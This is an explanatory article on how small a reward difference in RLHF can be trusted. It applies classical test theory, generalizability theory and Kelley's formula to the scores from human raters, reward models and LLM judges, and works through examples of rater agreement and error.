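# How small a reward difference can be trusted when raters and reward models are noisy

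## How ratings become rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on people's judgements of its responses. Raters compare the model's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model can then give any new response a numerical score. A training algorithm uses these scores to make the language model more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. Some developers replace the raters or the reward model with another language model that judges the responses.

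Developers use human ratings to train models on qualities that a program can't check. A program can check a sum, and developers do train models on such checks. But when the task is to pick the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a person has to choose, and people differ in their choices.

Scores that come from such choices contain error, as other measurements do. Training acts on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the *reward gap*, even when it is tiny. The smallest gap that still indicates a difference in quality depends on how the scores are produced.

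### Choices and scales

A rater can score a response on its own, say four points out of five, or compare it with another response to the same prompt. Training usually relies on comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them between four and nine responses to rank for each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings and used the raters' separate scores for overall quality, from 1 to 7, to evaluate the finished models.

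Raters can also record how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that has no tie, so a rater who finds no difference must still pick a side. Most developers then keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected, so weak and strong preferences look the same in the data. When Meta trained Llama 2, it used the strength of preference to set a margin by which the preferred response should outscore the other. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had diminished.

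### From choices to a scale of scores

The standard tool for turning wins and losses into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It gives every response a score *r* and supposes that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the reward gap:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

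The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives about 55%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The curve is almost straight near zero, where each tenth of a point adds about two and a half percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gap as the log odds of the preference, so a gap of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, and a gap of 0.2 means about 1.2 to 1.

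Only differences between scores are meaningful on this scale. Adding five points to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 3.1 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the responses their contractors had written averaged zero. Because the zero point is arbitrary, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility and recommends testing a reward model on pairs that were not in its training data.

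A small gap can therefore mean that the scores are right and raters would split 55 to 45, or that the scores are off by a few tenths of a point and the true gap is zero or reversed. The formula treats the scores as exact, so it predicts the same split in both cases.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists the model's assumptions about raters. Preferences must be transitive, so that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single number must capture everything that raters care about, and the probability of a preference must depend only on the difference between two such numbers. It must also make no difference which rater judged which pair. Real preference data often violate these conditions. The model is still a useful approximation, but a gap of 0.2 means a 55% chance of preferring the higher-scored response only as far as the approximation holds.

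### Reward models and LLM judges

Developers train a reward model to score responses that nobody has rated. They take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built its reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it for one pass over the human preference data; longer training brought no gain.

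Fitting means adjusting the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$$

The loss for a pair is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability that the network assigns to the rater's choice. It is 0.69 when both responses have the same score, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability that the network assigns to the rejected response. A pair with equal scores therefore has a gradient of size one half, which moves the scores in favor of whichever response the rater happened to choose.

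An LLM judge, which is a general-purpose language model given a written instruction to assess responses, needs no such fitting. Lambert reproduces the instruction from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Under it, the judge should weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the two responses, and end with a verdict for A, B or a tie. Under other instructions, the judge scores responses in points. These points lack the Bradley–Terry interpretation because nobody has fitted them to choices. One point on a judge's ten-point scale might correspond to a 60% preference or a 90% one, and a developer can find out which only by comparing the judge with raters.

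### What training does with the scores

The simplest use of a score is best-of-*n* selection. The language model writes *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The developer can send that response straight to the user or use it as an example for further training. Only the order of the scores matters, so the top response is chosen whether it leads by a hundredth of a point or by five points.

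Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. For each response, the algorithm computes an *advantage*, which measures how much better the response did than expected. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage produces a larger change. Algorithms define "expected" differently.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested on simulated robots and Atari games and which OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict the reward. The advantage is, roughly, the reward minus the prediction. With a prediction of 3.15, a response that scores 3.2 has an advantage of 0.05 and one that scores 3.1 has an advantage of −0.05. (For language models the reward usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from the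 model as it was before this stage, which is left out of these figures.)

PPO also limits each step. It takes the ratio of an action's probability after the change to its probability before, where an action is the next word or piece of a word, and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. This limit makes training much more stable. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this range and −0.39 with no limit or penalty. But the limit applies only to the size of a step, so if an error in the score gives the advantage the wrong sign, PPO still takes a step in the wrong direction.

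Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the predicting network, which is typically about as large as the language model and costs memory and computation to match. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the method first appeared, the model wrote 64 responses to each question, and the average score of the group took the place of the prediction. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The result is the *group-normalized advantage* of response *i*:

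$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of responses in the group. For example, a group of four responses with scores of 2.9, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4 has a mean of 3.15. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.13. Dividing by 4 gives 0.0325, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, about 0.18.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Group-normalized advantage |
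|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | −0.25 | −1.39 |
| 2 | 3.1 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 3.2 | +0.05 | +0.28 |
| 4 | 3.4 | +0.25 | +1.39 |

Every word of a response receives the advantage of the whole response, so training on this group makes each word of response 2 less likely and each word of response 3 more likely because their scores differ by a tenth of a point. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on convention. Some programs divide the sum of squares by three instead of four, which raises the standard deviation to 0.21 and shrinks the two middle advantages to 0.24 in size. Many also add a very small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores are equal. Under either convention, dividing by the standard deviation rescales any noise in the scores along with the signal.

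In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow when a reward model's scores have low variance over the responses that the language model is likely to write. This holds even if the reward model is perfectly accurate, because accuracy depends only on whether it puts pairs in the right order. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the variance, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles that minimum. The proof concerns plain gradient ascent, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It still explains why developers want reward models that spread responses out, although a model can also spread them out wrongly.

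### Where error enters

The first source of error is disagreement among raters. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. If every pair of responses had the same reward gap and raters chose independently, this rate would mean that about 84% of raters favoured the better response, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 1.6. Real pairs vary, and some must have much smaller gaps.

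The labels also depend on which people were sampled and which pairs they judged. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. The drop is modest, but all these raters worked for the same project. The choice of pairs matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response in the data is plainly bad, a reward model may learn about format and refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness. Such a model can do well on easy pairs and still have no basis for ranking two good responses.

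Two reward models trained on identical labels will give somewhat different scores to the same response, because the new output layer starts from random values and the training data come in random order.

The scoring call comes last. A language model ordinarily picks each word partly at random, so an LLM judge may give a response 7 points and then give the same response 8 a minute later. According to Lambert, a common way to reduce this variation is to set the judge's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most probable word. An ordinary reward model doesn't generate words, and it gives the same response practically the same score each time.

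Errors from all these sources are either random or systematic. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, so it averages out over many. A rater who finds two responses equally good may pick A one time and B the next, but a hundred such choices will split close to fifty-fifty, which is correct. Systematic error shifts the score of a given response in the same direction every time, so repeating the measurement does not remove it. Suppose raters have favoured long responses regardless of content, and the reward model has learned to add 0.3 points for length. A long response that deserves 2.9 will then score 3.2 every time and beat a shorter one that correctly scores 3.1.

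Whether an error is random or systematic depends on which step is repeated. Errors caused by chance in training vary from run to run, so averaging several reward models would reduce them. But a developer who trains against a single reward model gets the same error on every call. Repeated scoring can measure only the error that varies between calls, so a score that never changes may still be wrong.

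Suppose two responses to the same prompt score 3.1 and 3.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means that about 52.5% of raters would prefer the second. Best-of-n selection would keep the second and discard the first, and GRPO, in the group of four above, would make the second more likely and the first less likely. Is so small a gap a good enough reason to train towards the second response?

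## Measurement theory applied to reward differences

If two exam candidates get 61 and 62 marks for an essay, a different examiner might have ranked them the other way round. During the twentieth century, psychologists and statisticians worked out how large such a difference has to be before chance in the marking becomes an unlikely explanation. Their methods need little change to apply to reward scores such as 3.1 and 3.2. The response replaces the candidate, and the rater, reward model or LLM judge replaces the examiner.

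### Observed score, true score and error

Classical test theory starts from one equation:

$$X = T + E$$

*X* is the observed score, *T* the true score and *E* the error. The true score is the average a response would get if the measurement were repeated endlessly, so the errors average zero. The errors are also uncorrelated with the true scores, so the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. *Reliability* is the share of the observed variance that comes from the true scores. It ranges from 0, when the scores are all error, to 1, when they contain no error.

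Nobody can observe a true score, but an analyst can estimate reliability by measuring the same things twice and correlating the two sets of scores. High reliability means only that the scores are consistent. *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate.

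The *standard error of measurement* (SEM) expresses the error in points:

$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD of observed scores} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

In the Lab's example, scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The SEM is therefore about 1.6 points, and a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points on either side of a score.

A comparison of two scores contains two errors. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't subtract the errors, which are as likely to pull apart as to cancel, so their variances add. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times the SEM. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, and this gives the *smallest detectable difference*:

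$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{SEM} \approx 2.77 \times \text{SEM}$$

For the Lab's benchmark this comes to 4.4 points, which is larger than the 3.2-point margin on either side of a single score. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses the same formula to find the smallest difference between two AI systems that an LLM judge can detect on a benchmark. Anand also tested the threshold on pairs with no true difference, made from separate batches of answers from the same system. The usual comparison method detected a difference in 2.5% of these pairs, so the threshold was, if anything, slightly strict.

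Suppose that one rater scores many responses to the same prompt on a seven-point scale. The true scores have a variance of 0.50 and the errors a variance of 0.80. These figures are invented, but it is not unusual for a rater's scores to contain more error than signal. The observed scores have a variance of 1.30 and a standard deviation of 1.14. The reliability is 0.50 divided by 1.30, or 0.38. The SEM is 0.89, and the smallest detectable difference is 2.48 points.

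The true gap between two randomly chosen responses has a variance of 2 × 0.50, so its standard deviation is 1.0. If true scores are normally distributed, only about 1% of pairs differ by more than 2.48, the smallest gap that one rating per response can detect. A gap of 0.1 is about a twenty-fifth of that.

The smallest detectable difference limits false alarms but can miss real differences. When the true gap is exactly 2.48, the observed gap falls short of 2.48 half the time. The true gap would have to be about 3.5 for the observed gap to pass the threshold four times in five. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a pair that the analyst picked before seeing the scores. The 64 responses that DeepSeek's model wrote to each question form 2,016 pairs, and if all 64 were equally good and noisily scored, about 100 of those pairs would pass. The 5% rate is a research convention, and training may call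 for a different rate.

### Separating the sources of error

Generalizability theory splits classical test theory's single error term, *E*, into parts by source. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out the theory in 1972 in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, which Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, calls its "initial, defining treatment". Brennan and Liao (2020) list over 300 works on the theory in *Generalizability Theory References*.

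The theory calls a condition of measurement that could have been different a *facet*. Raters are the obvious facet of a reward. In the simplest design every rater scores every response to one prompt, and each score is a sum of four parts:

$$X_{ir} = \mu + a_i + b_r + e_{ir}$$

Here μ is the overall mean. The response effect *a* is the distance of response *i*'s true score from that mean. The rater effect *b* is rater *r*'s general leniency, or severity if it is negative. The last part, *e*, contains whatever remains, both this rater's particular liking for this response and plain chance. The variance of each part is a *variance component*. With severity added, the invented example looks like this:

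| Source | Variance component | A large value means that |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 0.50 | responses differ in true score |
| Rater | 0.20 | some raters give higher scores to everything |
| Response by rater, plus residual | 0.80 | raters disagree about which responses are better, or score erratically |

The earlier calculation did not include the rater component of 0.20 because a single rater scored every response with the same severity.

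The true score, which the theory calls the universe score, is now an average over all the raters the developer would accept. Robert Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) gives the example of one investigator who accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as markers of essays, and another who wants high school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but their variance components may differ, and so may the true scores of the same essay. A developer must likewise choose between, say, the contractors on its payroll and the people who will eventually use the model.

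A *generalizability study*, or G-study, estimates the variance components. Suppose that ten raters each score the same 20 responses and the 200 scores happen to match the example exactly. The 20 response averages then have a variance of 0.58. Because each average is taken over ten raters, this includes a tenth of the residual variance, or 0.08. Subtracting that gives a response component of 0.50. The ten rater averages have a variance of 0.24, which includes a twentieth of the residual variance, or 0.04, so the rater component is 0.20.

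To estimate the residual variance, the analyst subtracts the response's average and the rater's average from each score, then adds back the overall average. Squaring the 200 remainders, adding them up and dividing by 19 × 9 gives 0.80. This is an ordinary analysis of variance, used here to estimate the sizes of the components rather than to test a hypothesis.

Real data give less tidy estimates. A variance component close to zero can get a negative estimate, which analysts usually report as zero. The response component is often the least certain because its precision depends on the number of responses, and 20 is few. Anand had the same problem when comparing systems instead of responses. The estimate of the smallest detectable difference was good to about 7% either way, but the uncertainty in the variance between systems exceeded 100% of its value. A developer would have to pool G-studies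 over many prompts to estimate the response component more precisely.

With only one score per rater and response, the 0.80 also combines a rater's liking for a particular response with chance. If a rater gives an unexpectedly high score once, we can't tell whether that rater would do it again. To separate liking from chance, raters have to score the same responses more than once, as in Anand, where every judge scored everything three times.

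### Adding raters

A *decision study*, or D-study, uses the estimated components to predict how precise another design would be before it is run. It divides each error component by the number of conditions that the new design averages over. With *n* raters who all score every response, the error variance is 0.80/*n*.

| Raters per response | Reliability | SEM | Smallest detectable difference | Random pairs with a larger true gap |
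|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 2.48 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.11 | 27% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 54% |

Even with sixteen raters per response, far more than developers usually use, almost half of all pairs would remain unresolved. The SEM shrinks only with the square root of the number of raters, so detecting a gap of 0.1 would take about 615 raters per response.

The last steps look smaller in the reliability column than they are. Going from 5 raters to 16 adds only 0.15 to the coefficient but raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 3.1 to 10. Brennan prefers the ratio partly because halving the error variance always doubles it. By Brennan's calculation, raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more observations, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

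Anand tested the division rule on LLM judges. Under this rule, averaging *k* judges should divide the variance from their disagreements about systems by *k*, if those disagreements are independent. Anand grouped nine judges at random into panels of two or three and measured the remaining variance. It was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the prediction, with a median of 1.01.

A D-study also shows whether money is better spent on more raters or on repeated scoring. Suppose that repeated scoring has split the 0.80 into 0.50 for raters' lasting preferences among the responses and 0.30 for chance. If one rater scores everything ten times, only the 0.30 shrinks, and the smallest detectable difference falls from 2.48 to 2.02. No number of repetitions would bring it below 1.96. If two raters each score everything once, it falls to 1.75.

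Brennan gives an example from a California science test in which raters marked students on five practical tasks. With one rater, the generalizability coefficient, which is reliability calculated for several facets, was 0.70. Adding a second rater would have raised it only to 0.72, while adding five more tasks would have raised it to 0.82. The raters agreed well, but each student's performance varied from task to task. For LLM pipelines, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance, most often the choice of judge, while temperature and further repetitions mattered much less. It recommends a small pilot study with a broad set of plausible judges, and warns that the result depends on which judges and prompts the pilot includes.

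### Shared and separate raters

The figures in the table hold only if the same raters score both responses. Suppose two responses deserve 3.1 and 3.2, and a strict rater takes half a point off everything. If that rater scores both, they get 2.6 and 2.7, and the gap is still 0.1. If a neutral rater scores the first response and the strict rater scores the second, they get 3.1 and 2.7, so the worse response scores 0.4 higher.

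Each score includes a rater effect *b*, which cancels in the difference between two scores from the same rater. If the raters differ, the difference in their severity remains in the score difference. Every rater scores every response in a *crossed* design, while each response has its own raters in a *nested* design, which adds the rater variance to the error. With one rater per response, nesting raises the error variance from 0.80 to 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.00 and the smallest detectable difference from 2.48 to 2.77. The smallest detectable difference rises from 1.11 to 1.24 with five raters per response, and from 0.62 to 0.69 with 16.

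Brennan calls the error without the severity term *relative* and the error with it *absolute*. Relative error is right for ranking responses that the same raters have scored. A developer who keeps every response scoring above 4 points for further training is comparing scores with a fixed standard, so absolute error applies, and the rater's severity counts in full even when there is only one rater.

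The penalty for separate raters is small here because the invented raters differ much less in severity than in taste. It would be large if they had similar tastes but differed widely in severity. LLM judges can also differ in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studies these differences in essay scoring, using models that exam researchers developed for human markers and that estimate each rater's severity. A developer who splits the responses to one prompt among several judges, or switches to a new version of the judge halfway through, unintentionally nests the judges within responses.

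How much harm differences in judge strictness do depends on the training algorithm. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a strict judge does no harm if it scores the whole group, even if a lenient judge scores the next prompt's responses. PPO's value network has no information about which judge will score a response, so a strict judge lowers the advantages of the whole batch.

Rater severity is one source of correlated error. When the same rater scores two responses, their absolute errors have a correlation of 0.20, and multiplying 2.77 by the square root of 1 − 0.20 gives 2.48 again. Other sources of correlation also reduce the error in the difference. If two responses differ by a single sentence, a rater's fondness for their common style raises both scores. In Brennan's synthetic data set of ten people scored on two criteria, the errors correlate at 0.51, and the error variance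 of the difference is 0.23, about half of what it would be with independent errors. The smallest detectable difference for a typical pair may therefore be too strict for two near-copies, although their true gap is likely to be small as well.

### Facets that a study holds fixed

A G-study can measure the error from a facet only if the facet varies. Take the single rater again, with lasting preferences of variance 0.50 and chance error of variance 0.30. If an analyst has only this rater score every response twice, the rater's preferences recur on both occasions, and the analyst cannot distinguish them from true differences between the responses. The analyst finds a "true" variance of 1.00, an error variance of 0.30, a reliability of 0.77 and a smallest detectable difference of 1.52. Against the universe of all acceptable raters, the reliability is still 0.38 and the smallest detectable difference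 is 2.48.

Brennan's module shows the same shift with a writing test that has three essay topics and two raters. If the topics stand for many others that the examiner could have set, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74. If the examiner will only ever use those three, it is 0.88. The essays and marks are the same in both cases, but a student's particular strength on these topics counts as error in the first calculation and as true score in the second. Either coefficient can be legitimate, but 0.88 doesn't support conclusions about other topics. Fixing every facet would remove all error by definition, which Brennan calls nonsensical.

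This mistake is easy to make with automated rewards because one judge is easy to run repeatedly. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, describes one judge under one prompt as a fixed, hidden condition of every verdict, so the data have no separate variance component for the judge. An ordinary reward model is the extreme case because a study of repeated calls would estimate its SEM as near zero. To measure the error from its training seed and its raters, a developer would have to vary those as well.

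Repeated calls to a judge sometimes return a stored answer instead of a new judgment. Anand's judges ran through a service that stored earlier answers, and at first 99.8% of the repeated calls returned byte-for-byte copies, so the residual variance came out as zero. Anand noticed because each call should have had its own response identifier.

Most of a measured signal can depend on the instrument used to measure it, and a study with only one instrument can't detect this. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) used five instruments, or ways of eliciting a preference, to measure what eight language models appear to prefer among 15 outcomes. Of the preference signal specific to a model, 87.6% depended on the instrument. The generalizability coefficient was 0.348 with five instruments and 0.051 with one, the design that published studies use. Reaching 0.80 would take about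 38 instruments. The study measured models, not responses, so these figures don't transfer to rewards.

Varying the raters also can't reveal a bias they all share. If every acceptable rater favors long responses, that preference is part of the average over all acceptable raters, so it counts toward the true score and doesn't appear in any variance component. The Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about LLM judges, which can agree closely with one another because they all favor whichever response comes first. A gap must therefore exceed the smallest detectable difference to be trusted, since a smaller one may well be chance, but exceeding it shows only that the chosen raters would, on average, prefer one response.

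### The same calculation for votes

When raters choose between two responses instead of scoring them, their severity doesn't affect the result, because a strict rater still has to pick one. But a majority can arise by chance. With *n* independent votes, the standard error of the winning share is at most 0.5/√*n*. If 55% of votes favor one response, it takes 385 votes for a 95% interval to exclude an even split, because 1.96 × 0.5/√*n* must be less than 0.05.

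| Share preferring B | Bradley–Terry gap | Votes before a 95% interval excludes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 1,537 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 385 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 97 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 25 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. If all of OpenAI's 40 or so contractors had voted on a single pair, they would have had to split at least 27 to 13 for the result to pass. As with scores, a true preference of the stated size has an even chance of passing at these vote counts. To detect a true 55% preference four times in five, a developer would need about 780 votes.

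The votes must also be independent. One rater who judges the same pair 385 times reveals only that rater's preference, and an LLM judge at temperature zero will repeat its answer. Presentation order can affect the votes more than preference does. In Anand's pairwise experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first than when the judge saw it second. If two responses were equally good, that shift would give the one shown first about 54% of the votes, and collecting more votes in the same order would only make the false majority look more certain.

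Checking a single reward gap of 0.2 against raters would take 385 votes on that pair. Nobody collects that many votes on one pair to train a reward model, but the gap could still be meaningful, because the model could in principle learn from other pairs to predict a 55% preference correctly.

### Spread and position on the scale

Reliability is a ratio, so it changes with the responses even if the raters don't. Suppose the language model improves and its 20 responses to the prompt are now all good, where they used to be mixed. The true variance drops from 0.50 to 0.05, and true gaps between random pairs now have a standard deviation of only 0.32. The raters make the same errors as before, so the SEM for one rater is still 0.89 and the smallest detectable difference is still 2.48. But the reliability of one rater falls from 0.38 to 0.06, and that of 16 raters from 0.91 to 0.50. A reliability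 that a developer measured early in training can be badly out of date by the end.

In a simulation with checklists, Zhu kept a judge's error rate at 4.72% of the items and varied how much the responses differed in quality. A standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no verdicts ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. The coefficient is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy. On short answers that Zhu had constructed, an LLM judge that made errors got almost the same value as an error-free scorer. Anand found a similar effect in benchmarks. On test items that Anand had selected for telling systems apart, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores, but only 1.9% among ten leading models of similar ability.

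For this reason the SEM is usually the better figure to report. Cronbach, after whom the most widely used reliability coefficient is named, concluded late in life that a coefficient is a crude device and that the SEM is the most important single thing to report about an instrument (*How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, 2026).

One weakness of the SEM is that it depends on the units. Dividing every reward by ten also divides the SEM by ten, without making the measurements more precise. The smallest detectable difference for Anand's selected items was 1.24 points on a five-point range, the largest of four sets, but these items also spread the systems out the most. Relative to that spread, they were the second most precise. An SEM in points is useful for judging gaps on the same scale, but a comparison of two reward models must account for how widely each spreads its scores.

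The SEM can also vary along a scale. Exam researchers estimate a *conditional* SEM for each score level, and *Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment* (2025) notes that many testing agencies publish these. On a seven-point scale, raters who all admire a response can't score it above 7, so their scores vary less near the top. This makes the SEM smaller there, but it also shrinks the real differences between responses.

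On the Bradley–Terry scale, the error in a reward gap grows as the votes become more lopsided. With 100 votes on a pair, the standard error is 5 percentage points for an even split and about 2 points for a 95-to-5 split. Converted into reward gaps, these standard errors are 0.20 and 0.46. The curve from gaps to probabilities is nearly flat at its ends, so a small error in the percentage there produces a large error in the gap. An average SEM can therefore be too large for close pairs and too small for lopsided ones.

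### Kelley's formula

The calculations so far treat a gap as either detectable or not. A developer may instead want the best estimate of a true score, whatever its precision. Truman Kelley, an American psychologist, gave a formula for this, which Brennan writes in a form equivalent to:

$$\hat{T} = \text{mean} + \text{reliability} \times (X - \text{mean})$$

The estimate moves the observed score towards the mean, and moves it further when the score is less reliable. High scores tend to be high partly through luck, and this adjustment removes the expected luck. The estimate equals the observed score when reliability is 1, and equals the mean for every response when reliability is 0, because the scores then contain no information about which response is better.

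Best-of-*n* selection shows the effect. In the original example, with one rater and a reliability of 0.38, the top-scoring response of four scores on average 1.17 points above the mean, but its true score is on average only 0.45 points above. The selected response is still better on average than a random one, but by less than half the measured margin.

The same shrinkage applies to a gap between two responses from the same set. If one rater's scores differ by 0.1, the estimated true gap is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.78. If scores and errors are normal, the chance that the higher-scored response is truly better is about 52%. That chance rises to 56% if five raters find the same gap, and to 62% if 16 do. Even when one rater's gap is 2.48, which just reaches the smallest detectable difference, the higher-scored response is truly better only 89% of the time. True gaps that large are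 rare, so a good deal of a 2.48 gap is usually error.

When all responses have the same reliability, Kelley's formula changes the distances between their scores but not their order. The order can change when some responses have more ratings than others. Suppose the mean is 3.0, one rater gave response A 4.5 points, and 16 other raters gave response B an average of 4.3. Because different raters scored A and B, differences in rater severity count as error, and the reliabilities are 0.33 for A and 0.89 for B. The estimated true scores are 3.5 for A and 4.2 for B. B is very probably the better response, although A's raw score is 0.2 higher.

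## What repeated human ratings show

The worked examples so far used invented variance components. Researchers can estimate real ones only if several people rate the same response or one person rates it more than once, and few public preference datasets include such repeated ratings. For example, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of differences between pools of raters, HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores, and in PRISM no two people rated the same conversation.

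### How often raters agree

Consistency between raters is usually measured by the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters of the same pair pick the same response. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. On the helpful and harmless data that Anthropic released in 2022, its researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, as Wu reports in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Wu's own 50 raters matched that dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. For *Aya Model* (2024), people compared responses to 100 prompts a second time in each of five languages. They agreed with the first ratings 67.4% of the time on average, from 57% in Serbian to 77% in Russian.

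Two raters choosing at random would agree on half the pairs on average. *Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. If raters choose each side equally often, 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

More recent studies with expert raters report similar figures. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43 overall, 0.50 on law and regulation, and 0.35 on the arts. *SocialArena* (2026) gave three raters four possible labels. All three chose the same label for 39.2% of samples, and two of the three did for another 52.5%. Two raters picked at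 random would therefore agree 57% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, which gives a kappa of about 0.42. *TaP* (2025) found the highest recent agreement on open preferences, nearly 80% on 300 prompts.

Raters agree more when they look for something definite. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two of six annotators checked each of 90 responses for one named fault, and the two agreed on 88.9% of them. Expertise also seems to matter. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay people rated how far emotional-support replies soothed, reframed or endorsed. The experts' kappas were 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40. For lay raters, the reliability of a single rating was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, so about three quarters or more of the variance in a lay rating was error. The experts judged a smaller set, and the 95% interval for their lowest kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

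Some published reliabilities are far higher because they describe averages. *LLMAdBench* (2026) split its ratings of advertisements in chatbot replies into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between the preferences estimated from each half. Each estimate pooled many votes, and a single vote can be much less reliable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) is an outlier because it found similarly high agreement between individual annotators. Nine annotators scored 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. A set of responses ranging from useless to excellent could produce such a figure even if the annotators could not tell two good responses apart.

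### Two ways to reach 73%

An agreement rate is an average over pairs, and very different sets of pairs can have the same average. Suppose that every pair is equally hard and each rater independently picks the majority's choice with probability *p*. Two raters agree when both pick it or both miss it:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

The solution is *p* = 0.84, the same share as for InstructGPT's contractors. Suppose instead that 46% of pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and raters choose at random on the other 54%. They would agree on all of the first group and half of the second, so total agreement would again be 73% (46% plus 27%). More than half the pairs would then have a true gap of zero, and their labels would contain no information about quality.

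Separating these cases takes at least four raters per comparison. Three votes between two options are either unanimous or split two to one, and a two-to-one split always contains exactly one agreeing pair of raters. With three raters, the agreement rate therefore determines the share of comparisons that are unanimous. In the research-report study, 71.4% agreement implies unanimity on 57.1% of comparisons, and the experts were unanimous on 57.8%.

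| Outcome | All pairs equally hard | 46% clear, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 raters agree | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 3 raters agree | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 4 raters agree | 49.6% | 52.8% |
| 4 raters split 2–2 | 10.9% | 20.3% |
| 5 raters agree | 41.6% | 49.4% |
| 5 raters split 3–2 | 18.2% | 33.8% |

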